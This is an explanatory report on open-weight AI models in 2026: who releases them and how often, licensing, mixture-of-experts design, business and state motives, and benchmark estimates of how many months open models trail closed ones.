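# Open-weight AI models: how often countries release them, how they are adapted, and how far capability spreads

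## What open-weight models are and who makes them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output, and a large language model has billions or trillions of them. Since 2025, developers in China have released most of the strongest open-weight models, though companies and public bodies in the United States, France and several smaller countries also publish them. The best American models are closed, which means people can use them only through the developer's app or interface, or through a licensed host.

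### Weights, training and access

A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights start out random, so its first predictions are useless. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how far its predictions were from the actual next token, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces this error. Each step replaces a weight w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the size of the error and η is a small step size. After this long first phase, the developer usually adds shorter rounds that train the model to follow instructions, work through problems in steps and refuse harmful requests. All this training changes the same weights, so anyone who can alter them can alter the model's refusals as well as its other behavior.

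A person who uses a closed model cannot access its weights. Prompts go to servers that the developer or its host controls, and only the answers come back. The company can filter the traffic, raise the price, retire a version or close an account. Governments can also restrict access to models through these servers. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, mentions a brief ban that summer on overseas access to Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic.

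*Beyond DeepSeek*, a 2025 Stanford brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, treats release as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that anyone can download under various terms. At the open end, users can run the model without the developer's application programming interface (API, the channel through which one program calls another) and keep their data on their own machines. The developer cannot see what they do with the model or withdraw their copies.

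### Open-weight and open-source

Publishing a model's weights does not make it open source as programmers use the term. Source code is the form in which people write and change ordinary software. Weights are closer to the finished product. A training run produces them, and anyone who wants to understand or repeat that run also needs the data and the code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software and a newer one for AI, makes this point in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026). It argues that when a developer withholds data and code, choices from early in development become the defaults for everyone downstream, who may be unable to audit or correct them.

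Few releases meet its definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. OLMo, a family of language models from the American nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a more complete release, with training data and code published along with the weights. According to AI World, which tracks open AI projects, OLMo ranks first on the Openness Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Researchers can search OLMo's training text for a given passage, or train the model again with part of the data removed and compare the results. When only the weights are released, they can still probe the finished model and train it further, but they have to guess what went into it.

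A model can be easy to download but have a licence that limits how businesses may use it. According to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but restricted commercial use of a related 2.4-trillion-parameter model. RedMonk also reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to the earlier K2. The French company Mistral uses a modified MIT licence with a revenue carve-out for Mistral Medium 3.5, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). It is uncertain how far such terms are binding, because open-source licences rest on copyright and the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights.

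### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest open-weight models share a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary, dense model uses every weight to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of each layer into separate blocks, called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their results, Σ gᵢ(x)·Eᵢ(x), where x is the numerical representation of the token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the share the router gives that expert. For all the other experts, gᵢ(x) is zero, so the software skips their calculations.

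A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the number active for any one token. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts DeepSeek-R1, which the Hangzhou startup DeepSeek published in January 2025, at 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. The active count determines how much computation each token takes. At roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, R1 needs about 74 billion operations per token, an eighteenth of what a dense model with the same total would need. All 671 billion parameters must still be held in memory, because the next token may use any of the experts. At one byte per parameter, they fill 671 gigabytes, which takes at least nine data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Model names often include both numbers. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active.

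Mistral used the mixture-of-experts design before DeepSeek did, in its Mixtral models. DeepSeek's version has many small experts, plus shared ones that process every token. Meinhardt and colleagues connect the design's popularity in China to American export controls on advanced chips, which give developers there a reason to get more out of limited computing power. Even with this design, the largest models are too big for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and RedMonk thinks it very unlikely that people will run it locally. Most of its users will therefore send their prompts to someone else's servers, as they would with a closed model. But any company with enough hardware can host Kimi K3, so customers who dislike one host's price or rules can switch to another and keep using the same model.

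### Hugging Face and OpenRouter

Most of the public data on open-weight models comes from two companies. One is Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers upload models and datasets for others to download. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than two million public models for 2025. By the end of November 2026 the site had more than three million models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn figures. The 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01 percent of the total, account for almost half of all downloads.

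A "download" in these statistics is any request for a model's files. An automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds to the count each time, while a company that copies the weights once and serves a million customers may add only one download. Uploaders can also tag the model they started from, so the site can count derivatives, which are models that others make from existing weights, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on new data or tasks).

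OpenRouter passes developers' requests to companies that run AI models, both open-weight and closed. A developer connects a program to it once and names a model with each request. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the venture investor Tunguz values OpenRouter's statistics because developers there can compare price and performance daily and switch models quickly, though he adds that OpenRouter is not the whole AI economy. It measures use in tokens and handled about 25 trillion a week in mid-2026, according to a Mozilla figure reported by Tech.eu. Its statistics exclude models that people run on their own machines and requests sent directly to a model developer's own service.

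### How the lead moved to China

Developers published model weights long before people talked about a race. RedMonk cites two examples, the image-recognition model AlexNet from 2012 and OpenAI's first GPT model from 2018. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine months, for reasons that it said included spam and offensive output. It kept GPT-3's weights closed in 2020.

After ChatGPT launched in late 2022, Western companies led in open-weight models. Lambert and Brand, who track about 1,500 open language models, found that Mistral's first models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, dominated early adoption. Meta took the lead in 2024 with Llama 3, which came in a range of sizes under a licence that allowed wide use. Many Chinese laboratories built their first models on Llama.

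In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Until then, this capability had mostly been available only through closed interfaces. DeepSeek described its training methods and released the model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) argues that R1 mattered mainly because others could fine-tune it, put it into products, or use its outputs to train smaller models (called distillation), and less because of its rank among models. Hugging Face's business depends on open releases, so it has reason to favour this account, but the behaviour of Chinese companies fits it. Baidu, whose chief executive had loudly advocated closed models, went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. Investors also reacted to R1, and the chipmaker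 Nvidia had the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history.

R1 was only part of the cause. Lambert and Brand trace the rise of Alibaba's Qwen family to Qwen 2.5, which came out in September 2024, four months before R1, and attracted developers who wanted a base for their own models. They also report that the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024 on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. China took the lead in cumulative downloads about seven months later, in late July 2025. By December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories that ranked above the best American open-weight model on Arena, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

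### Who releases open weights in late 2026

Lambert and Brand assign each developer to the country of its headquarters and call this an imperfect proxy. For example, the American company Deep Cogito presented Cogito v2.1 in November 2025 as the leading open-weight model from the United States, but it was a fine-tuned version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

Two recent releases show that the field is still widening. Amazon unveiled its first open-weight model around the start of December 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, citing CNBC. In September, the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), at a university in Abu Dhabi, published K2-Horizon, which has 375 billion parameters. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, which catalogs open models, lists its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as 37.8, compared with 48.6 for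 GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

| Country | Main developers (model families) | Named by |
|---|---|---|
| China | Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), MiniMax, Xiaomi (MiMo), Tencent, Baidu (Ernie), ByteDance | Lambert and Brand; Meinhardt and colleagues |
| United States | Nvidia (Nemotron), OpenAI (gpt-oss), Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama), Microsoft (Phi), IBM (Granite), Ai2 (OLMo), Thinking Machines (Inkling), Amazon | Lambert and Brand; RedMonk; UA.News |
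| France | Mistral | Tech.eu |
| South Korea | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI, Upstage | Hugging Face |
| Switzerland | A public consortium | Mozilla |
| United Arab Emirates | IFM (K2-Horizon) | Interconnects |

The smaller producers rely more on government support. In 2025, South Korea's government chose the five organisations above to build competitive domestic models. Three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at the same time in February 2026. The Swiss consortium trained its national model on public supercomputers and, as with OLMo, released the data and training code along with the weights.

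American and Chinese developers differ in how much they publish and in the size of their models. According to baeke.info's (2026) summary of Hugging Face data, the largest open model from a Chinese laboratory was bigger than anything from an American one in almost every month of 2026. Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai release almost nothing below 70 billion parameters. Alibaba and Tencent release models across the whole range of sizes, and Alibaba says its Qwen family has more than 460 open models. American releases such as Gemma and Granite tend to be small enough to run on a company's own hardware, though Nemotron and Inkling are large.

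The list of open-weight developers changes because each developer decides model by model whether to release the weights. OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025 after years of closed releases. Meta switched to closed weights with Muse Spark in 2026. It then announced a smaller open model, Muse Glimmer, but had not yet released the weights when RedMonk wrote in early September.

Companies have different reasons for giving away models that are expensive to build. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, IBM sells consulting, and Alibaba sells cloud computing. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no comparable business. RedMonk points to Chinese state funding, including an $8 billion national investment fund. Meinhardt and colleagues consider government support substantial, but neither the only cause of China's success nor certain to last. Open models earn little directly. The Open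 Source Initiative cites a Mozilla estimate that they account for 20 percent of usage, measured in tokens, but only 4 percent of revenue. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," but Amazon released its own open-weight model about a year later.

Commercial doubts have therefore not stopped the releases so far, and no single company or government controls them. The remaining question is what happens when developers in several countries keep publishing strong models that anyone can change.

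## How often each country's developers release new models

Open-weight releases can be counted in three ways, and a different country or company leads on each. A repository count includes every separate upload to a site such as Hugging Face, whether it holds a new model or a converted copy of an old one. A flagship count includes only each developer's new leading general-purpose models. A count of record-setting releases is smaller still, because it includes only models that scored higher than every earlier open-weight model. "Release cadence", the usual term for how often new weights appear, can refer to any of the three.

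### Repositories

The United States leads by number of repositories. From January to July 2026, the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories, far more than any other organisation, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report. Over the same period, the number of public models on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million, an increase of about 2,500 a day. Of all models on the site, 85.6 percent have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. The roughly 1,500 models that Lambert and Brand track are a tiny part of the total.

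A repository count can rise without any new capability, because a developer may upload one model several times in different sizes and number formats. AMD published many converted versions of very large models in those seven months, but no original model above 100 billion parameters. Software agents also create repositories. According to 凤凰网, about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026 came from a client that identified itself as an agent.

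AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026) filters out some of this by counting only repositories with at least 500 downloads or ten likes. Nvidia still comes first, with more than 600 repositories in a year, though these include datasets and training code as well as models. Nvidia supports AI World's research programme, but Hugging Face's own count also puts the company first.

Chinese developers started releasing open-weight models later than American developers, but their output grew faster. Hugging Face found that popular American organisations had published more repositories over the years, many of them from Meta and Google, while the number from Chinese organisations rose steeply after DeepSeek-R1. ByteDance and Tencent each increased their releases eight- to ninefold in 2025.

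### The largest models

Chinese developers lead by a wide margin in model size. In the first seven months of 2026, the largest Chinese open model released each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. The largest original American model had fewer than 130 billion in five of those months. In the other two, the largest were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Inkling, from the American startup Thinking Machines, with 952 billion.

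The press accounts of these figures are not quite consistent. 华尔街见闻 dates Nemotron 3 Ultra to "May and June", which, with Inkling in July, makes three exceptional months and leaves only four others. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* also gives five of seven, without listing the months. Artificial Analysis (2026) dates Ultra's announcement to 31 May, and NVIDIA's model page (2026) dates its release on Hugging Face to 4 June. The count of five probably includes Ultra only in June, which would make January to May the ordinary months. The figure is still best treated as approximate, because 华尔街见闻 also lists Trinity-Large, from the American company Arcee AI, among the original models above 100 billion parameters without giving its exact size or month.

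Judging by the parameter counts, China's largest new model appears to have been bigger than America's in all seven months, although summaries of the Hugging Face report put China ahead in "almost every month". Even in the month when China's largest model was smallest, it had 754 billion parameters, more than any original American model except Inkling. Inkling came out in July, the same month as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is about three times its size. These figures are for total rather than active parameters, and bigger models are not always better.

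Like the earlier Cogito v2.1, most American releases above 100 billion parameters in this period were adaptations of Chinese models, either fine-tuned versions or conversions for particular hardware. Trilogy AI's *The Resurgence of US Open LLMs* similarly reports that American developers largely fine-tuned models from abroad until the last months of 2025.

According to 华尔街见闻, Hugging Face says several Chinese laboratories now skip small models because quantization tools let people run large ones on local machines soon after release. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. Developers used to start with a small version and work up, but laboratories now have less reason to do so.

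### Record-setting releases

A company can release its best model yet without it being the best open model available. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model* reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 48 at its release on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The next-best American open model in that comparison, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored 39. Ultra therefore raised the American record by nine points, but not the overall open record, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had already scored 54.

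Chinese developers set the clearest records of 2026. In AI World's July comparison, Kimi K3 ranked ahead of every other open-weight model and behind only two closed ones, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Records also depend on the test, and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, set one in cybersecurity about two months later. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China cite a finding by NIST, the American standards agency, that Zhipu's newest model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

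Western developers released models more often in the autumn. Thinking Machines, Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and the American startup Reflection all published models that drew attention. Inkling-2-Mini, from Thinking Machines, received 6,921 likes on Hugging Face in 13 days, the fastest start of any Western model there. It scored only 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, well below the best open models, so its popularity must have causes other than its score.

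### Dates of release

Developers often announce a model, offer it through an API and publish its weights on different days. Nvidia published weights four days after its announcement. Meta took much longer with Muse Glimmer, but by the end of November 2026 the 30-billion-parameter version was out and had 1.25 million downloads. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Z.ai let people try GLM-5.3-Flash under the name Ox Alpha before confirming in late August that the model was its own. It also reports that a larger GLM-5.3 seemed close. The Zhipu model in the House committee's account, which outsiders were testing in September, was probably this larger GLM-5.3.

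A preview is weaker evidence of an open release. Tunguz (2026) lists Alibaba's preview of a Qwen 3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters on 19 July 2026. A different version, Qwen3.8-27B, followed in August and broke Hugging Face's record for early likes. Tunguz also gives 16 July for Kimi K3 without distinguishing the service's launch from the release of the weights. Kimi K3's weights were probably public by the end of July, because no other model fits Hugging Face's maximum of 2.78 trillion parameters for that month.

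Sources also disagree on dates. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) places DeepSeek-R1-0528 in April 2025, though the number in its name suggests 28 May. Tunguz dates Inkling's release to 15 July, while Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), which uses the site's own records, dates it to 14 July. The compilation lists 15 notable releases in 29 days, about one every two days, ranging in size from a speech model with 556 million parameters to Inkling.

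Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) dates new flagships from Z.ai and MiniMax only to the end of 2025. Nvidia spread its Nemotron 3 family over half a year. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Nano was released in December 2025, followed by Super, with Ultra still to come.

| Developer | Model | Date | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
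| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | Weights | Hugging Face |
| DeepSeek | R1-0528 | Spring 2025 | Weights (update) | Willison |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Mid-July 2026 | Planned end of preview | Tunguz |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 (2.4 trillion) | 19 July 2026 | Preview | Tunguz |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Weights | 凤凰网 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Weights | Willison |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | By early June 2026 | Weights | The Decoder |
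| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Launch | Tunguz |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | Weights | Willison |
| Z.ai | Next flagship | End of 2025 | Weights | Hugging Face |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Weights | Hugging Face |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3-Flash | Late August 2026 | Name and API prices | Nolan |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 (probably) | By September 2026 | Weights | House Homeland Security Committee |
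| MiniMax | M2 | 2025 | Weights | Hugging Face |
| MiniMax | Next flagship | End of 2025 | Weights | Hugging Face |
| Tencent | Hy3 | 2 July 2026 | Weights | Hugging Face |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 2025 | Weights | *Open-Source Speed Demon* |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer 30B | Autumn 2026 | Weights | 凤凰网 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | Weights | Willison |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | Weights | *Open-Source Speed Demon* |
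| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Super | Between February and May 2026 | Weights and training data | *Open-Source Speed Demon* |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4 June 2026 | Weights | NVIDIA |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling | 14 July 2026 | Weights | Hugging Face |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-2-Mini | By mid-November 2026 | Weights | 凤凰网 |
| Mistral | Model not named | Autumn 2026 | Release | 凤凰网 |

Mistral was due to publish the weights of Mistral Large 4 in late October 2026. 凤凰网 lists a Mistral release among the autumn's notable ones but does not name the model, so it is unconfirmed whether Large 4 was released on time.

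### Intervals between flagships

Only Moonshot, Z.ai and Nvidia have enough dated flagships here to calculate a median interval between releases. For a developer with three models, the median is half the time between the first and last releases, whatever the date of the middle one. Moonshot's three models run from July 2025 to July 2026, so its median is six months. Nvidia's three have a median of just under three months. Z.ai has four flagships, with gaps of about five months, five and a half months and three months, so its median is about five months.

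These numbers overstate Nvidia's pace, because Nano, Super and Ultra are three sizes of one planned generation, while Moonshot and Z.ai were replacing older flagships with better ones. The Chinese medians are also upper limits, because adding any flagship missing from the table would shorten them. If GLM-5.2 followed a GLM-5 and a GLM-5.1, as its number suggests, Z.ai published three versions in the first half of 2026, or about one every two months.

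How often DeepSeek releases models is harder to measure because it released R1-0528 and V3.2 in the roughly eighteen months between R1 and the planned end of V4's preview. Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, then the closed Muse Spark, then Muse Glimmer in autumn 2026.

Developers have a practical reason to release new models often, because interest in an open model fades quickly. It peaks almost as soon as the model comes out, and engagement lasts about six weeks on average, according to research cited by Hugging Face. If a developer waits six months between flagship models, then for most of that time its latest one will already have lost much of the community's attention. Hugging Face credits DeepSeek's series of releases with keeping it competitive as rivals appeared.

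### Selling access and cloud services

An open-weight developer can still charge customers to use the model on its own servers. Nolan, citing a report in *The Information*, writes that DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan (about $70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. Its API business had a gross margin of 82.9 percent. Any other host could have offered the same models at lower prices, so the margin is good evidence that a developer can release open weights and still run a profitable API. The company as a whole lost 715 million yuan over the same period.

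Moonshot has also held talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3, and wants up to 30 percent of the revenue from K3 services on their clouds. The talks were at an early stage in August and may not have led to a deal. A licence with commercial conditions lets a developer negotiate for such a share, which it could not do if anyone could host the model for free.

Alibaba and Baidu can use free models to bring customers to other things they sell. Hugging Face describes Alibaba's releases as part of a plan that joins its models to its cloud and chips. Baidu supports its own AI chip, Kunlunxin, and its own programming framework, PaddlePaddle, alongside its open Ernie models. This account of the companies' strategies is Hugging Face's interpretation, but it fits their businesses. Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan began training models so they could fit them to their own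 products and stop depending on outside suppliers. Those reasons do less to explain why they also publish the models.

Developers may also release models partly to attract investors. Z.ai and MiniMax each announced plans to go public soon after releasing their strongest open models at the end of 2025. DeepSeek has hired banks for a possible listing in Shanghai and was seeking about $7.4 billion at a valuation of $74 billion. A widely used model is useful publicity when a company is raising money, but the evidence for this motive is mostly timing.

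### Demonstrating hardware

Nvidia and AMD have a simpler reason to publish models, which is that a model tuned for a company's chips gives customers a reason to choose that company. Hugging Face found that both companies optimise many of their releases for their own hardware, and describes the models as demonstrations of what the chips can do. This also explains the large repository counts, because each conversion of a popular model can show that it runs well on a particular chip.

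Nvidia's own flagship models fit the explanation. They don't match the best Chinese models on capability, but they are fast, and speed is what a chip maker would most want to show. On the hosting service DeepInfra, Nemotron 3 Ultra produces more than 300 tokens per second, compared with 50 to 100 for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Nemotron 3 Super was the fastest model in its size class.

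It is harder to tell whether the strategy sells chips. In Hugging Face's autumn figures, models linked to Nvidia hardware made up 41.6 percent of the leading models, up slightly from 40.8 percent in June. Developers disclosed no training hardware for about half of the leading models, so Nvidia accounts for roughly four-fifths of the rest. Nvidia was already dominant before it released so many models of its own, so the figures cannot show how much those models helped. Many Chinese developers have begun to do something similar by releasing models with explicit support for domestic chips.

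### Chinese state support

The Chinese government supports open releases through written policy and funding. According to the House committee, the State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee also quotes researchers at a state academy who describe combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning cheap models that users later find hard to leave. It says state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help leading developers sustain heavy losses.

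*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which low prices and open weights spread Chinese models abroad, and wide use helps developers improve them. The committee goes further and calls open-weight distribution a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent.

Both accounts come from American government bodies that examine China as a rival, and the committee's foreword compares AI models with Huawei's network equipment. Their evidence is stronger on policy and money than on who decides to release a model. The order of events also makes it unlikely that companies opened their weights just because Beijing told them to. DeepSeek published R1 about seven months before the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025, and Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 even earlier. Baidu kept its models closed until 2025, which would be strange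 if the state had already ordered companies to publish.

Hugging Face's account fits this order better. It describes the AI+ plan as a turn towards using AI throughout the economy, building on the data centres and computing hubs that the state had set up since 2017. R1 gave companies a cheap model to run on this infrastructure. On this account, the government helped pay for the infrastructure and then backed a practice that companies had already taken up. State money may also help explain how developers can afford to publish so often while losing money, but it does not explain the timing of particular releases, which competition between the laboratories explains better. The support is not unconditional, since the committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

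### Why leading American developers publish less

The most successful American developers have more to lose from publishing their models' weights. In July 2026, 43.5 percent of the businesses in the payments company Ramp's index were customers of Anthropic, and 39.7 percent were customers of OpenAI. Only 6.1 percent of businesses with AI spending paid for the hosting platforms that mainly serve open and Chinese models. If Anthropic published the weights of its best model, those platforms could sell access to it too.

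Fear of copying is another reason for developers to keep their weights closed. The House committee says federal investigations found that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models and reproduce their abilities. Closed weights do not prevent this, but they let a company block accounts and limit how much a rival can collect. This motive is hard to separate from protecting revenue, because a copied model also reduces the developer's sales.

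Safety is easier to identify as a reason for keeping a model's weights closed when the company also restricts access to the model itself. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks, and publishing the weights of a model withheld for that reason would make little sense. For less dangerous models, safety and commercial interest both favour keeping the weights closed, and outsiders can rarely tell which mattered more.

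Competition from China pushes some American developers to release open models. Hugging Face reports that Western organisations want open models they can use commercially without relying on Chinese ones, which makes releases such as gpt-oss and Gemma more urgent. On 30 July 2025, Willison speculated that OpenAI might be delaying gpt-oss because it wanted the model to be clearly better than the Chinese ones. OpenAI published the weights six days later.

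## How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Researchers measure it by giving both kinds of model the same tests, finding the date when a closed model first scored as high as the open one, and counting the months in between. Estimates for 2026 range from four to eight months. They differ because the testers chose different tasks, compared different closed models and started counting from different dates.

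The choice of starting date alone can change the measured lag by months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6 on its Capabilities Index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, with 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. The lag is more than eight months if counted from the August 2025 release of GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and was the most recent record-holder that Kimi K2.6 had overtaken.

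### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one score. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. To calculate the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score up to that day, found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, and counted the days since. The average gap in score was 8 points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

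The "not significantly better" standard is generous to open models. Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark results many times, recalculating every model's score each time, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in as few as 5 percent of the resamples. If Epoch required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the lag would be six months. The choice of standard matters because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6's confidence interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's main estimate of 158.2.

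An earlier Epoch estimate, published in October 2025, covered the period since January 2023. Its headline figure was a gap of three months, and the detailed result was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch plotted the best open score and the best overall score over time, then measured how many months apart the two lines reached each score. To allow for noise, it counted slightly lower scores as matches, so DeepSeek-V2 (125) counted as having caught up with GPT-4 (126) after about 14 months. The gap varied widely over the period. It closed completely in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and opened again in September with OpenAI's o1-mini.

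The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. Four months lies well inside the earlier estimate's interval, the second estimate covers only five months of releases, and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates.

### The wait for the next release

The lag also depends on how often developers release open models. As a simplified illustration, suppose that closed models improve steadily, that each new open model is L months behind when it comes out, and that a new one comes out every T months. The lag starts at L and grows by one month every month until it reaches L + T just before the next release, so it averages L + T/2.

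If each open model is four months behind the frontier when it is released (L = 4), the average lag is 5 months when a new one comes out every two months, and 7 months when one comes out every six. The two-month difference is due entirely to slower releases.

Epoch's four-month average already includes this wait, because Epoch measured the lag on every day of the period, not only on release days. Adding T/2 would count the wait twice. The October 2025 method also includes it, since no open model achieves scores just above an old open record until the next release. If strong open models appeared about every two months in early 2026, an average lag of four months implies that they were about three months behind when they came out.

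Government testers usually compare models' release dates, so their figures leave out the wait for a better open model. If an open model is six months behind at release and no better one comes out for six weeks, the lag grows to seven and a half months, averaging six and three-quarter months over those six weeks.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

The longest estimate of the gap comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It found the model similar to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

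CAISI used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined them using item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Applied to AI models, the method gives the probability that model i solves task j as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI weights all domains equally, and all benchmarks equally within each domain.

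CAISI then converts ability to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

The gap varied widely by subject. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On difficult hacking puzzles, it solved about 32 percent, against 71 percent for GPT-5.5. It also did much worse than GPT-5.5 on the two tests whose questions were not public. It scored 46 percent against 79 on a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, and 44 percent against 78 on PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting a working program in another programming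 language.

DeepSeek had reported that V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only two months old. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing any scores, so it could not have picked benchmarks on which the model did badly. It gives margins of error for the models' scores but not for its eight-month estimate.

The next model CAISI tested was closer to the best closed models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. For mathematics it used a special prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

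| Test (scores in percent) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
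| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight coding model, but measured it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The mathematics and science tests are too easy to separate the leading models, so any estimate that relied on them would show almost no lag.

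Two models are too few to show that the American lead shrank from eight months to six. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from different companies, and their PortBench scores differ by less than the margin of error.

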